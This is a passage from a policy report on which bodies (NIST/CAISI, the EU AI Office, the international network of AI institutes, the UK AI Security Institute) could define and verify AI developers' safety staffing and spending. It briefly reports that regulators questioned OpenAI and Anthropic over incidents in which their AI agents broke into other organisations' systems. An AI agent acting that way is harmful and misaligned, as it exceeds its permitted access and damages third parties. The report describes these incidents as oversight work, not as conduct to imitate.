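Political control is a separate risk, because a president could change the meaning of the taxonomy even if no company asked for it. The clearest example so far is the order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal language, which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). By the following afternoon, NIST had retitled its main web page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. NIST renamed the subject without a public draft, although it had spent 18 months consulting on a framework for managing AI risk.

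The order doesn't change what the law covers. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the new term includes the existing legal definition of AI, and that statutes and earlier documents keep the old term for now. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, and any proposal would need Congress to change the law. Renaming a field does little damage to a taxonomy, because a company's safety team does the same work under either name.

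A change in the categories would have a much larger effect. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it sought from consortium members, and had added a request to reduce "ideological bias". That July the administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Risk Management Framework. Neither decision was about spending, but both show that political appointees take an interest in NIST's definitions.

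If an administration defined "safety" as protection against foreign powers, criminals and terrorists, the invented developer could count its 100 security staff and the 50 people who work on misuse filters, or 15% of its researchers, but not its 60 alignment and interpretability researchers. The second developer, which had led under the narrow definition, could not count the 150 people it employs on alignment and interpretability. A later administration might widen the term to include work on biased hiring software, and the figures would change again even if no company reassigned any researchers.

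The president may also control the survey form. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency usually needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. There are fewer than ten American frontier developers, but under the rules, a questionnaire sent to most of an industry is presumed to meet that threshold. OMB could therefore delay the survey even if NIST had written every definition well.

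That matters more because CAISI seems to be moving closer to the White House. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. According to ABC News, some critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings, while others think the connection could bring it more prominence and money. A separate White House framework for testing frontier models, finalised in August, was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If the White House handled a taxonomy the same way, companies might know the rules while investors and researchers did not.

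Reducing one of these risks can increase the other. If NIST relied more on companies for money and staff, it would depend less on the White House, but the companies would gain influence. If the White House approved every category, it could overrule a company that wanted a generous definition, but it could also write a definition to suit itself. The taxonomy would need limits on what officials can change as well as the rules on company employees.

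### Would other countries accept an American definition?

Other countries have often used NIST's technical work. In 1997, NIST opened a worldwide competition for a new encryption standard. It chose a design by two Belgian cryptographers, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard. People across the world now use the standard to protect data, and they trust it largely because thousands of cryptographers outside the US government have tried to break it.

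NIST has also lost trust. In 2006 it published a method, promoted by the National Security Agency, for generating random numbers. Cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness, and in 2013 leaked documents strengthened their suspicion. NIST then advised against using the method and later removed it from the standard. Outsiders could investigate the suspicion by studying the mathematics. They couldn't check a definition of safety work that way, because no mathematical proof can settle a choice between two plausible categories, and the project records are confidential.

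CAISI's stated aims would make its taxonomy harder for other countries to accept. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), an announcement about a network of government institutes that CAISI helped to found, describes CAISI's participation as a way to promote practices that reflect "American values" and counter authoritarian influence. CAISI also publishes evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A Chinese developer is unlikely to let an agency that tracks competition with China decide whether its safety team counts in the taxonomy.

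Allied governments would have less reason to refuse. British staff helped with the 2025 edition of the attack taxonomy, and NIST has worked with Japan and Singapore to match its Risk Management Framework to their guidance. They might accept American definitions for a pilot, but a permanent arrangement would be harder because a change of president could alter the figures that European or Asian regulators used. A foreign government could protect itself by adopting a specific edition of the taxonomy and deciding whether to accept each revision. That would work for a few years, until the editions in use differed so much that companies had to report the same staff in different ways.

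An American definition could still be useful without foreign agreement, because most frontier developers are American. It would leave Mistral and the Chinese companies out of the comparison, as the Forum and the OECD mostly do now.

### What Congress could change

CAISI has no statute of its own. It depends on the commerce secretary's instructions and the annual budget, so a secretary can rename it or change its tasks without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

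The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to include the money in a spending law. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The cap matters for a taxonomy because these are the people who could tell a safety project from a product project.

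Obernolte was also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader draft bill that would put CAISI into law, address frontier model safety and ban many state AI laws. The committee approved other bills that would have NIST develop voluntary resources for documenting AI models and a voluntary programme to track their flaws. As Roll Call describes them, none of these proposals would define safety work or require companies to report what they spend on it. Congress could add that duty, but putting CAISI into law wouldn't by itself create a taxonomy.

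Committee approval also does not guarantee that a bill will become law. A Senate bill to give the earlier Safety Institute a legal basis cleared committee in July 2024 but expired when that Congress ended. Obernolte's bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless both houses have passed it by then.

Democrats take control of both houses that month. They will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing, and can demand documents about why CAISI stopped publishing and what it tells the White House. They will also have more say over CAISI's budget. The unanimous vote in June suggests a statute could keep support from both parties, although a bill that added duties for companies would probably divide them. President Trump could veto either bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

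A statute could protect the taxonomy by listing alignment, misuse safeguards and security as separate categories that no official may merge, and by requiring NIST to publish each draft, ruling and change with its reasons. It could also prevent revisions from taking effect until the next reporting year and require NIST to publish the old and new figures together. An administration could still underfund the work or appoint someone who disliked it, but it would have to ask Congress before removing alignment research from the count.

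## Could the EU AI Office make companies use one taxonomy?

A developer that offers its models in the EU has to answer formal requests from the European Commission, whereas it can ignore a NIST definition. The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department and isn't an independent agency. The EU AI Act gives the main powers to the Commission, so political leaders who also handle trade with Washington can influence how hard the Office presses an American company.

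The Office can probably already demand some figures on safety staff and spending. It could make companies report all their safety work under one taxonomy only if the EU changed the Act or the companies accepted a change to the Code of Practice.

### Its powers since August 2026

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document them. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risk is the risk of serious harm across the EU from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has it if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Both sets of duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

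The Commission can request information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model (Article 93). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for a misleading answer to a request for information (Article 101). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If the invented developer's turnover were above $4 billion, the maximum fine would exceed the $120 million a year it could save by defining safety work generously.

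The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, left these powers in place. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also gave the AI Office more to supervise, including systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

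The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, summarising Euronews' reporting). The reported questions cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but not safety spending.

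### Could it demand figures on safety staff and spending?

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires, or anything else that is "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". It doesn't have to suspect a breach or be investigating a systemic risk first, but it must state its legal basis and purpose. That is difficult to do for spending figures, because neither Article 53 nor Article 55 sets an amount that a company must spend on safety.

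The Code of Practice makes the request easier to justify. Companies can sign this voluntary document and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. For models with systemic risk, Measure 8.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company's management to oversee the resources given to the people who manage these risks. The measure lists staff, money, computing power and access to information, and requires the amounts to be "appropriate" for the risks.

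Companies don't have to report the amounts under Measure 8.2. But the Office can't judge whether a team's size is appropriate without knowing how many people it has, so it could reasonably ask any signatory for the number. Measure 10.1 helps too, because signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk management and show them to the Office on request.

The Code comes closest to requiring routine reporting in its rules on the teams that test models for dangerous abilities. Companies must give these teams adequate staff, computing power and engineering budgets. Before releasing a model, a company must also send the Office a Model Report that describes the access and other resources it gave the teams. A company could probably meet that requirement with a paragraph of prose, much as companies do in their HAIP reports.

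The Office could be more exact in a request under Article 91, because the request has to specify the information required. It could attach a table with definitions, such as the five-line one in the OECD section, and send it to every signatory. It would need to explain carefully why each line bears on compliance. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Commission request for information in a cement cartel investigation because the stated reasons were too vague, and an AI company would probably cite that case.

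Some of those lines would be hard to justify. The invented developer has 50 people on misuse filters and 100 on security, and the Code covers both kinds of work. Suppose ten of its 60 alignment and interpretability researchers test models before release, and the other 50 study problems that may arise in models several years away. The Office could ask about the first ten but would struggle to show why it needed to know about the other 50. The developer would then report 160 people, or 16% of its research staff. The second developer might report none of its 150 alignment researchers if they all did long-term work. A taxonomy limited to what the Office can demand today would miss much of the research that outsiders most want to count.

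The case is even weaker for a company that hasn't signed the Code, because Measure 8.2 doesn't apply to it. The company still has to show how it meets Article 55, and the Office could ask how many people work on that. Christoph notes that under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories can expect more requests for information and have to give more detail.

The AI Office would find it harder to check companies' answers than to get them. Article 92, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, lets the Commission evaluate a model when the information it receives is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets officials demand as much access to the model as the developer's own employees have. But access to the model wouldn't tell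 them how the developer divides its staff. They would have to request project records under Article 91, and Articles 91 to 93 don't let them inspect a developer's offices.

The EU has four ways to obtain figures:

| Route | What it could cover | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Request under Article 91 | Staff, money and computing power for managing systemic risk | The Commission |
| Guidance on Measure 8.2 | A common way for signatories to count these resources | The Commission |
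| Revised Code of Practice | Regular reports, possibly including long-term safety research | Each company that signs |
| Amended AI Act | All safety work, with a duty to report it | The European Parliament and EU governments |

Issuing guidance looks like the Office's quickest option. Signatories recognise in the Code that they must interpret its safety chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the Act. The chapter's drafters also wanted the Office to keep issuing guidance as the field develops, according to a note in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The Office could use guidance to settle whether contractors count, how to divide a person's time, and which security staff to include, but not to create a new duty.

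A revised Code could go further by asking signatories to report a percentage of research staff. This would fit Article 56 of the Act, under which codes should include key performance indicators "as appropriate" and signatories should report regularly to the Office. The Commission could not simply impose this, though. As passed in 2024, Article 56 let the Commission write common rules in an implementing act, a kind of secondary law, if a code was late or inadequate. The Commission has since judged the Code adequate, which seems to close that route. European standards may eventually give companies another way to show compliance, but JTC 21's delays make them a poor place to start.

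### What could it publish?

The Office could publish the definitions, its guidance and anonymised rulings on doubtful cases, but it would have much less freedom to publish each company's figures. Article 78 obliges the Commission to protect business secrets and other confidential information, and Samwald and colleagues apply it to everything that signatories send under the safety chapter. A list of research projects or a detailed split of computing power would almost certainly count as confidential. The Commission would have a better case for publishing a single percentage, because rivals could learn little from it, but a company could still go to court.

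Journalists could ask for the figures under the EU's rules on public access to documents. Those rules also protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

Industry totals would be safer. If ten developers answered, the Office could publish the median and range for each line, which would show whether alignment research was growing without identifying the companies behind the growth. With only three answers, even an average would be risky, because two companies that shared their figures could work out the third's. The drafters expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to about five to 15 providers, which is enough for a median but allows little breakdown by country or size.

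Signatories must publish summaries of their risk frameworks and Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but they can remove sensitive commercial information. So a developer could announce that 30% of its researchers work on safety while telling the Office in confidence that 6% work on alignment. The Office would know how the company had reached 30% but might be unable to disclose this. To publish comparable figures by company, it would need either the companies' consent or a clear rule in the Act.

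### Who would judge the doubtful cases?

The AI Office has more technical staff than the other candidates can clearly show for this task, but not many for its workload. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the safety unit. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Cybersecurity experience suits the table's security line better than its alignment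 and interpretability line.

If checking one developer's returns took two officials three months a year, checking ten developers' returns would take the equivalent of five full-time staff. That is about 13% of a team of 38, before anyone evaluated a model or investigated an incident. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

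Filling the posts may be as hard as funding them. The Commission normally hires EU citizens, which rules out many British and American researchers in the field, and it can't match what developers pay. It has sought contractors for some of the work through a call for tenders on AI safety, one part of which covers evaluating AI agents. But few firms can evaluate a frontier model, and those that can may want developers as clients. To address such conflicts of interest among outside evaluators, the July implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider their ownership, staff and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and requires the evaluators to declare their interests. The Commission could sensibly apply the same test to anyone who helps to classify safety projects.

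The scientific panel of independent experts could handle the hardest cases. The Act requires its members to be independent of AI companies, and the panel can alert the Office to systemic risks. It can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its tasks. By November 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was its chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). If a company and the Office disagreed about whether an interpretability project counted as product work, a few panel members could read the project records in confidence and give a reasoned opinion. The panel would need more staff support to do this every year.

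The Office could get measurement expertise from Eurostat, the Commission's statistics department, which compiles research statistics from national offices using the definitions in the OECD's *Frascati Manual*. Of the candidates, only the Commission and the OECD have both AI experts and experts in research statistics. The Office and Eurostat don't appear to have worked together on safety spending.

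Uuk also describes an open letter in which three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like computing power. It would make sense to verify claims about safety staffing too.

### How companies took part in drafting the Code

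The drafting of the Code is the best available evidence of how the Office would handle companies that wanted a generous taxonomy. Work began in September 2024 and the final text came out on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline. The drafting still took half the time NIST took to produce its Risk Management Framework.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*. They chaired or vice-chaired four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, had called for a minimum share for safety in 2024, but the final Code doesn't include one.

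Companies that develop general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German lobbying transparency group, complained that this gave the companies privileged access and had helped them to weaken the Code. The Commission explained that the Code was mainly addressed to model providers, and it had promised to give the minutes to the other participants. Its explanation is partly reasonable, because the drafters needed to know what developers could do in practice. But the developers could explain their objections to the chairs in a small meeting, while most other participants had to compete for attention with hundreds of people.

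Successive drafts of the Code tightened some requirements and loosened others. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators and said participants should not expect any in the final version, but it tightened the commitments on reporting. It also had a separate commitment not to retaliate against whistleblowers, which the final Code reduced to one of seven examples of a healthy risk culture.

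The first draft listed discrimination as a systemic risk, and the third draft made it optional. The final version is a little stronger than the third, because companies must consider non-discrimination when they list possible risks. They must also give the Office their Model Reports, redacted only where national security law requires it, and usually have to bring in outside evaluators who don't depend on the company financially.

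This doesn't establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Removing the indicators made companies harder to compare, which plausibly went against the public interest, and the companies had the opportunity to press for their removal. But we lack evidence that they did so and that it changed the chairs' minds. The chairs may have decided on their own that nobody yet knew which numbers were worth collecting. Even if companies did cause the change, it would look more like weak capture than strong, since the Code still gives the Office information it didn't have before.

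The indicators are still a warning for a taxonomy of safety work, because a percentage of staff or spending is the kind of number that the chairs left out. If the Office drafted the categories in the same way, it could publish the minutes of every meeting with developers, explain each later change to a category, and ask the scientific panel to approve the final list.

### Who signed, and who would accept the result?

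The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 8.2. Meta refused to sign, saying in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, aren't on the list either.

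This is better coverage than the Forum or the OECD has. Five of the Forum's six members signed, and so did Mistral and xAI, neither of which has filed a HAIP report. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a convenient place to test definitions of safety work, but it shouldn't have the final say on them because its members are the companies they would apply to.

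Signing the Code gives companies a simpler way to show compliance and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, "increased trust" from the Commission. They could lose interest if a revised Code required them to report their safety spending. Some might prefer to stay out, as Meta has, and face more questions without having promised to follow Measure 8.2.

The EU's legal force also depends on how firmly the Commission is willing to use it. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues with providers, and keeps its formal powers for cases where those aren't enough. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Requiring American companies to disclose their research budgets could easily become part of the same dispute, and the Commission might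 decide that the data wasn't worth the conflict.

The Act's reach is also somewhat uncertain. Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts disagree about whether it covers the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The main duties apply to models on the EU market, although the Code also covers their development. A developer might answer questions about a model it sells in Europe but refuse to answer questions about research on a model it never plans to release.

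Governments outside the EU had no vote on the Code and would have none on an EU taxonomy. They could still use the results. A developer usually has one safety team for all its markets, so the figures would describe the whole company. The EU could also propose its definitions to the other members of the Network.

Companies may choose to use the Code's definitions outside the EU. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document focused on "specific regulatory obligations" that covers both California's law on frontier AI and the EU Code. It uses the same four risk categories as the Code: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Part of its description of the cyberattack risk matches the Code almost word for word, and so do its exceptions to the rule on updating Model Reports every six months.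 By contrast, none of the Forum's members had adopted the Forum's term for a capability threshold.

OpenAI was much less specific where the Code is vague. Its section on responsibility for risk names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider in the EU and makes that company's board responsible for oversight. The section contains no figures for staff, money or computing power, and the Code doesn't require any in a public summary. OpenAI also describes severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, thresholds that come from California's law, not the EU's. If the AI Office leaves "appropriate" resources undefined and another government publishes an exact rule for counting safety staff, companies may well use that rule in Europe too.

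## Could the international network of AI safety institutes agree on one?

The Network links government bodies that study and test advanced AI, so it could bring technical expertise to a taxonomy without putting one government in charge. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They include the home governments of OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, but China is not a member.

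The US commerce secretary launched the plan for the Network in Seoul in May 2024, and the members first met in San Francisco that November. The US government had announced in September 2024 that the last place would go to Kenya, according to CSIS's think-tank paper *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Italy and Germany had signed the founding document, the Seoul Statement, and had looked like possible members.

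### Who would settle a disagreement?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the Network as a forum. The members planned to work together on research, testing, guidance and including more countries, but qualified most of these plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The United States was the first chair. NIST's fact sheet for the first meeting, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, left governance, structure and meeting frequency for the members to discuss there.

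They don't appear to have since published a charter, a budget or a voting rule, or set up a permanent secretariat. Governments and foundations did pledge more than $11 million at the launch for research on AI-generated content, but each funder kept control of its own money. The AI Safety Fund, which frontier developers help pay for, pledged $1 million of that total.

If nine members wanted to count training from human feedback as dual-use research and the United States wanted to count it as safety research, no published rule would settle the disagreement. Even a simple majority vote would first require members to decide how to count the votes of France and the EU, because France has its own seat and also belongs to the EU.

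The UK became Network Coordinator in December 2025. The coordinator helps shape the members' work, but the published descriptions of the role don't mention any power to settle disputes. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the role as one for 2026, so another country might take over before a taxonomy was ready. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, by Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), argues that informal governance and an ad hoc secretariat have limited the long-term impact of the international AI summits. The Network, which has met alongside one of those summits and at two research conferences, has much the same weakness. Companies filling in a safety return would have questions between meetings, and someone would need to be in place to answer them.

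### From safety to measurement

The members dropped "safety" from the Network's name in December 2025. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, reported from a draft document that the change reflected a "re-focus" of the Network's priorities. Two leading members had already dropped the word from their own names. In February 2025 the British technology secretary renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to reflect its focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime (Kyle, 2025). The US institute became CAISI that June.

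A taxonomy of safety work would have fitted the network's original mission well, since its members wanted a common understanding of AI safety risks and of ways to reduce them. The commentary *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that the members work towards consensus on some safety practices, starting with companies' safety frameworks.

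The network's new purpose is narrower. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members want internationally recognised ways to measure and evaluate what advanced AI can do. These methods would apply to models, whereas a taxonomy would cover how companies use their staff and money. The network has no charter, so no formal rule stops the members from maintaining a taxonomy. But they recently agreed to remove "safety" from the network's name, and a taxonomy would require them to agree on what counts as safety.

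### What the members have agreed

In the network's first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, false statements and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Safety staffing figures are similarly hard to compare if one company counts contractors and another doesn't.

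In December 2025 the members met researchers and companies in San Diego, and in February 2026 they published eight areas of consensus and five open questions, which the AI Security Institute lists in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed on points that few evaluators would object to, such as that evaluators should decide what they want to measure before they start, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, and consider different languages and cultures.

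The open questions were harder:

- whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the thing it measures could cause real harm
- what evaluators should prioritise when money and time are short
- what they should publish and what they should withhold
- how they should test whole AI systems and not only models
- how flexible a report template should be

The last question is the most relevant to a taxonomy, which only works if every company fills in the same form in the same way. Participants thought templates could be useful but couldn't agree on how flexible to make them.

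By July 2026 three of the five questions had answers, each from a single institute. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Singapore wrote about testing systems, Canada about sharing information and France about priorities. Nobody had answered the other two, about theories of harm and templates. Letting one institute publish its own view is a sensible way to make progress on research advice, but for a taxonomy it could lead to several competing definitions.

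The members also completed their first best-practice document when they met in Seoul that month. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and grade the answers with software, often another AI model. It doesn't cover how to design tests or interpret results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards and AI agents, and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. Those limits are reasonable for a first document, but they exclude much of what the Frontier Model Forum tried to classify in 2024.

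### How fast, and how precisely?

The members finished the guidance less than eight months after the San Diego meeting. NIST took more than twice as long to produce its Risk Management Framework. But the Network built on NIST AI 800-2, the US agency's own guidance on automated evaluation, and refers readers to it for detail in nearly every section. This suggests that the members can adapt an existing text quickly, but not that they could write a taxonomy from scratch in the same time.

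They also seem to have worked with less outside scrutiny than NIST does. Companies and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting, but the members have not described a public draft, a comment period or a vote. An outsider therefore can't tell who asked for a change or why the members accepted it, which makes the process weak on what Schmidt calls throughput legitimacy.

Some of the guidance is approximate. The Network recommends that evaluators use 70–80% of a test's questions while they adjust their methods and keep the other 20–30% for the final result. It says in a footnote that these percentages are a rule of thumb. An approximate range is fine for research, but on a spending form each company would pick the end of the range that suited it.

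The glossary is more exact. It defines 27 terms, and one of them, "safeguards", would be useful in a taxonomy. The Network defines safeguards as technical measures that developers use to stop people from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. The invented developer from the first section could count its 50 staff who work on misuse filters under this definition. But the 90 people who train its models from human feedback also teach those models to refuse dangerous requests, so the developer could report 5% of its research staff under safeguards or as much as 14%, depending on how it read the definition.

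The guidance also sensibly advises evaluators to write a precise definition of what they plan to measure, state what it leaves out, and measure its parts separately. If the Network applied this advice to safety work, it would probably produce a form with separate lines for alignment, safeguards and security, and a written list of exclusions.

### How the UK institute sorts safety research

Much of the Network's technical expertise comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body with roughly eight times CAISI's budget. It tests leading models before release and researches how to make AI safer. In *Artificial Intelligence*, AI minister Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the institute had found many vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. The institute's researchers would have a good chance of noticing if a company's "alignment"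 team spent most of its time on a product.

The institute also has to decide what counts as safety research when it awards grants, which is the most relevant experience any of the six candidates has. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on alignment and on keeping AI systems under control. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* requires each project to address either how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, or how to design systems that don't try.

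In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the AI Security Institute says it decides doubtful cases itself. It also judges each proposal on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team. Applicants could send in questions, and the institute published general answers after removing details that would identify a project. The second edition of its *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) came out two weeks after the first, half the four weeks that SC 42's working groups have to answer a single request.

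The answers are brief, though. Security and data privacy research qualifies "if linked to AI safety and security risks", with no test for deciding whether the link is strong enough. Applied to the invented developer, the published rules would leave most of its staff in doubt:

| Group | Staff | Do the fund's rules cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 60 | Yes, in most cases |
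| Misuse filters | 50 | Unclear, because the fund is for risks from misaligned systems and a filter mainly stops malicious users |
| Security | 100 | Only work with a link to AI safety and security risks |
| Training from human feedback | 90 | No specific answer |

A generous reader could count all 300 people and a strict one only 60, which gives the same range of 6% to 30% as before. The institute hasn't needed to narrow that range. A funder can turn down a doubtful proposal for being unoriginal or too expensive without deciding whether it is safety research, but whoever maintains a taxonomy has to classify every project. The fund's list of research areas wouldn't help much, because it covers the fund's priorities and not the whole field. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) explains that the list deliberately concentrates on areas that the AI safety community underrates.

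The AI Security Institute has shown that it can assess a large number of projects. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its timetable allowed one week for the first round of assessment. If a developer described each of its research projects in a page, the same staff could probably sort them in a few weeks, as long as the descriptions were honest.

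Checking whether they were honest would be newer work. The fund pays salaries only for people who work directly on a project and whose time has a full audit trail, so the institute has some experience with staff costs. But most of these grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's research budget. Neither the institute nor the Network seems to have surveyed companies or compared their accounts. The members' national statistical offices could help, but there is no sign that the Network has asked them.

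### OpenAI's money and the institute's independence

In February 2026 OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), about a fifth of the fund's £27 million total. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, governments and charities also back the fund. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant doesn't influence which projects are selected, but pays for more of those that experts had already reviewed. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the money.

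The institute defends its independence mainly by pointing to how it selects projects. It considers conflicts of interest from the first stage. Its researchers help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals but can't sit on the panel that assesses them, and a separate board makes the funding decisions. These are good rules, and OpenAI joined too late to influence the first shortlist. But each funder may also score applications by its own criteria, which weakens the institute's case.

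The fund's advisers have close ties to developers and grantees. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and Sydney Levine is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio is also an adviser, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, received one of the first grants. The advisers guide the fund's research direction, and there is no evidence that any of them chose the grant recipients. For a taxonomy, though, the ties of the people who set its direction would matter most.

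If the institute helped maintain a taxonomy, another member of the network should decide whether OpenAI's gift to the institute counts as safety spending. Similarly, someone other than the Forum should decide whether gifts to the Forum's fund count.

The institute depends on developers more for access than for money, because it can't force a company to hand over an unreleased model. In June 2026 the government told Parliament that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Like CAISI, the institute could lose some of that respect by ruling against a company. It also has more to lose since signing a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

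Staff also move between AI companies and this institute. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, previously worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Jade Leung also worked at OpenAI and became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A ban on such recruits would deprive the institute of much of its expertise, as it would CAISI.

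In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others proposed conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Companies shouldn't own the evaluators, do other significant business with them or pay them according to what they find, and evaluators should disclose what access they had. The institute seems to meet the conditions on ownership and payment, but not to fully meet the one on disclosing access. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked which developers had let it test their latest models before release, and Narayan declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Some secrecy about unreleased models is reasonable, but a body that ruled on safety figures would have to say whose records it had read.

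Parliament's Business and Trade Committee has also found the institute hard to reach. In September 2026 it complained that it had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting. *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government had by then abolished the institute's parent department. Like CAISI, the institute can lose its place in government when a new leader reorganises departments, and a taxonomy would need a more stable maintainer.

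### National interests and absent countries

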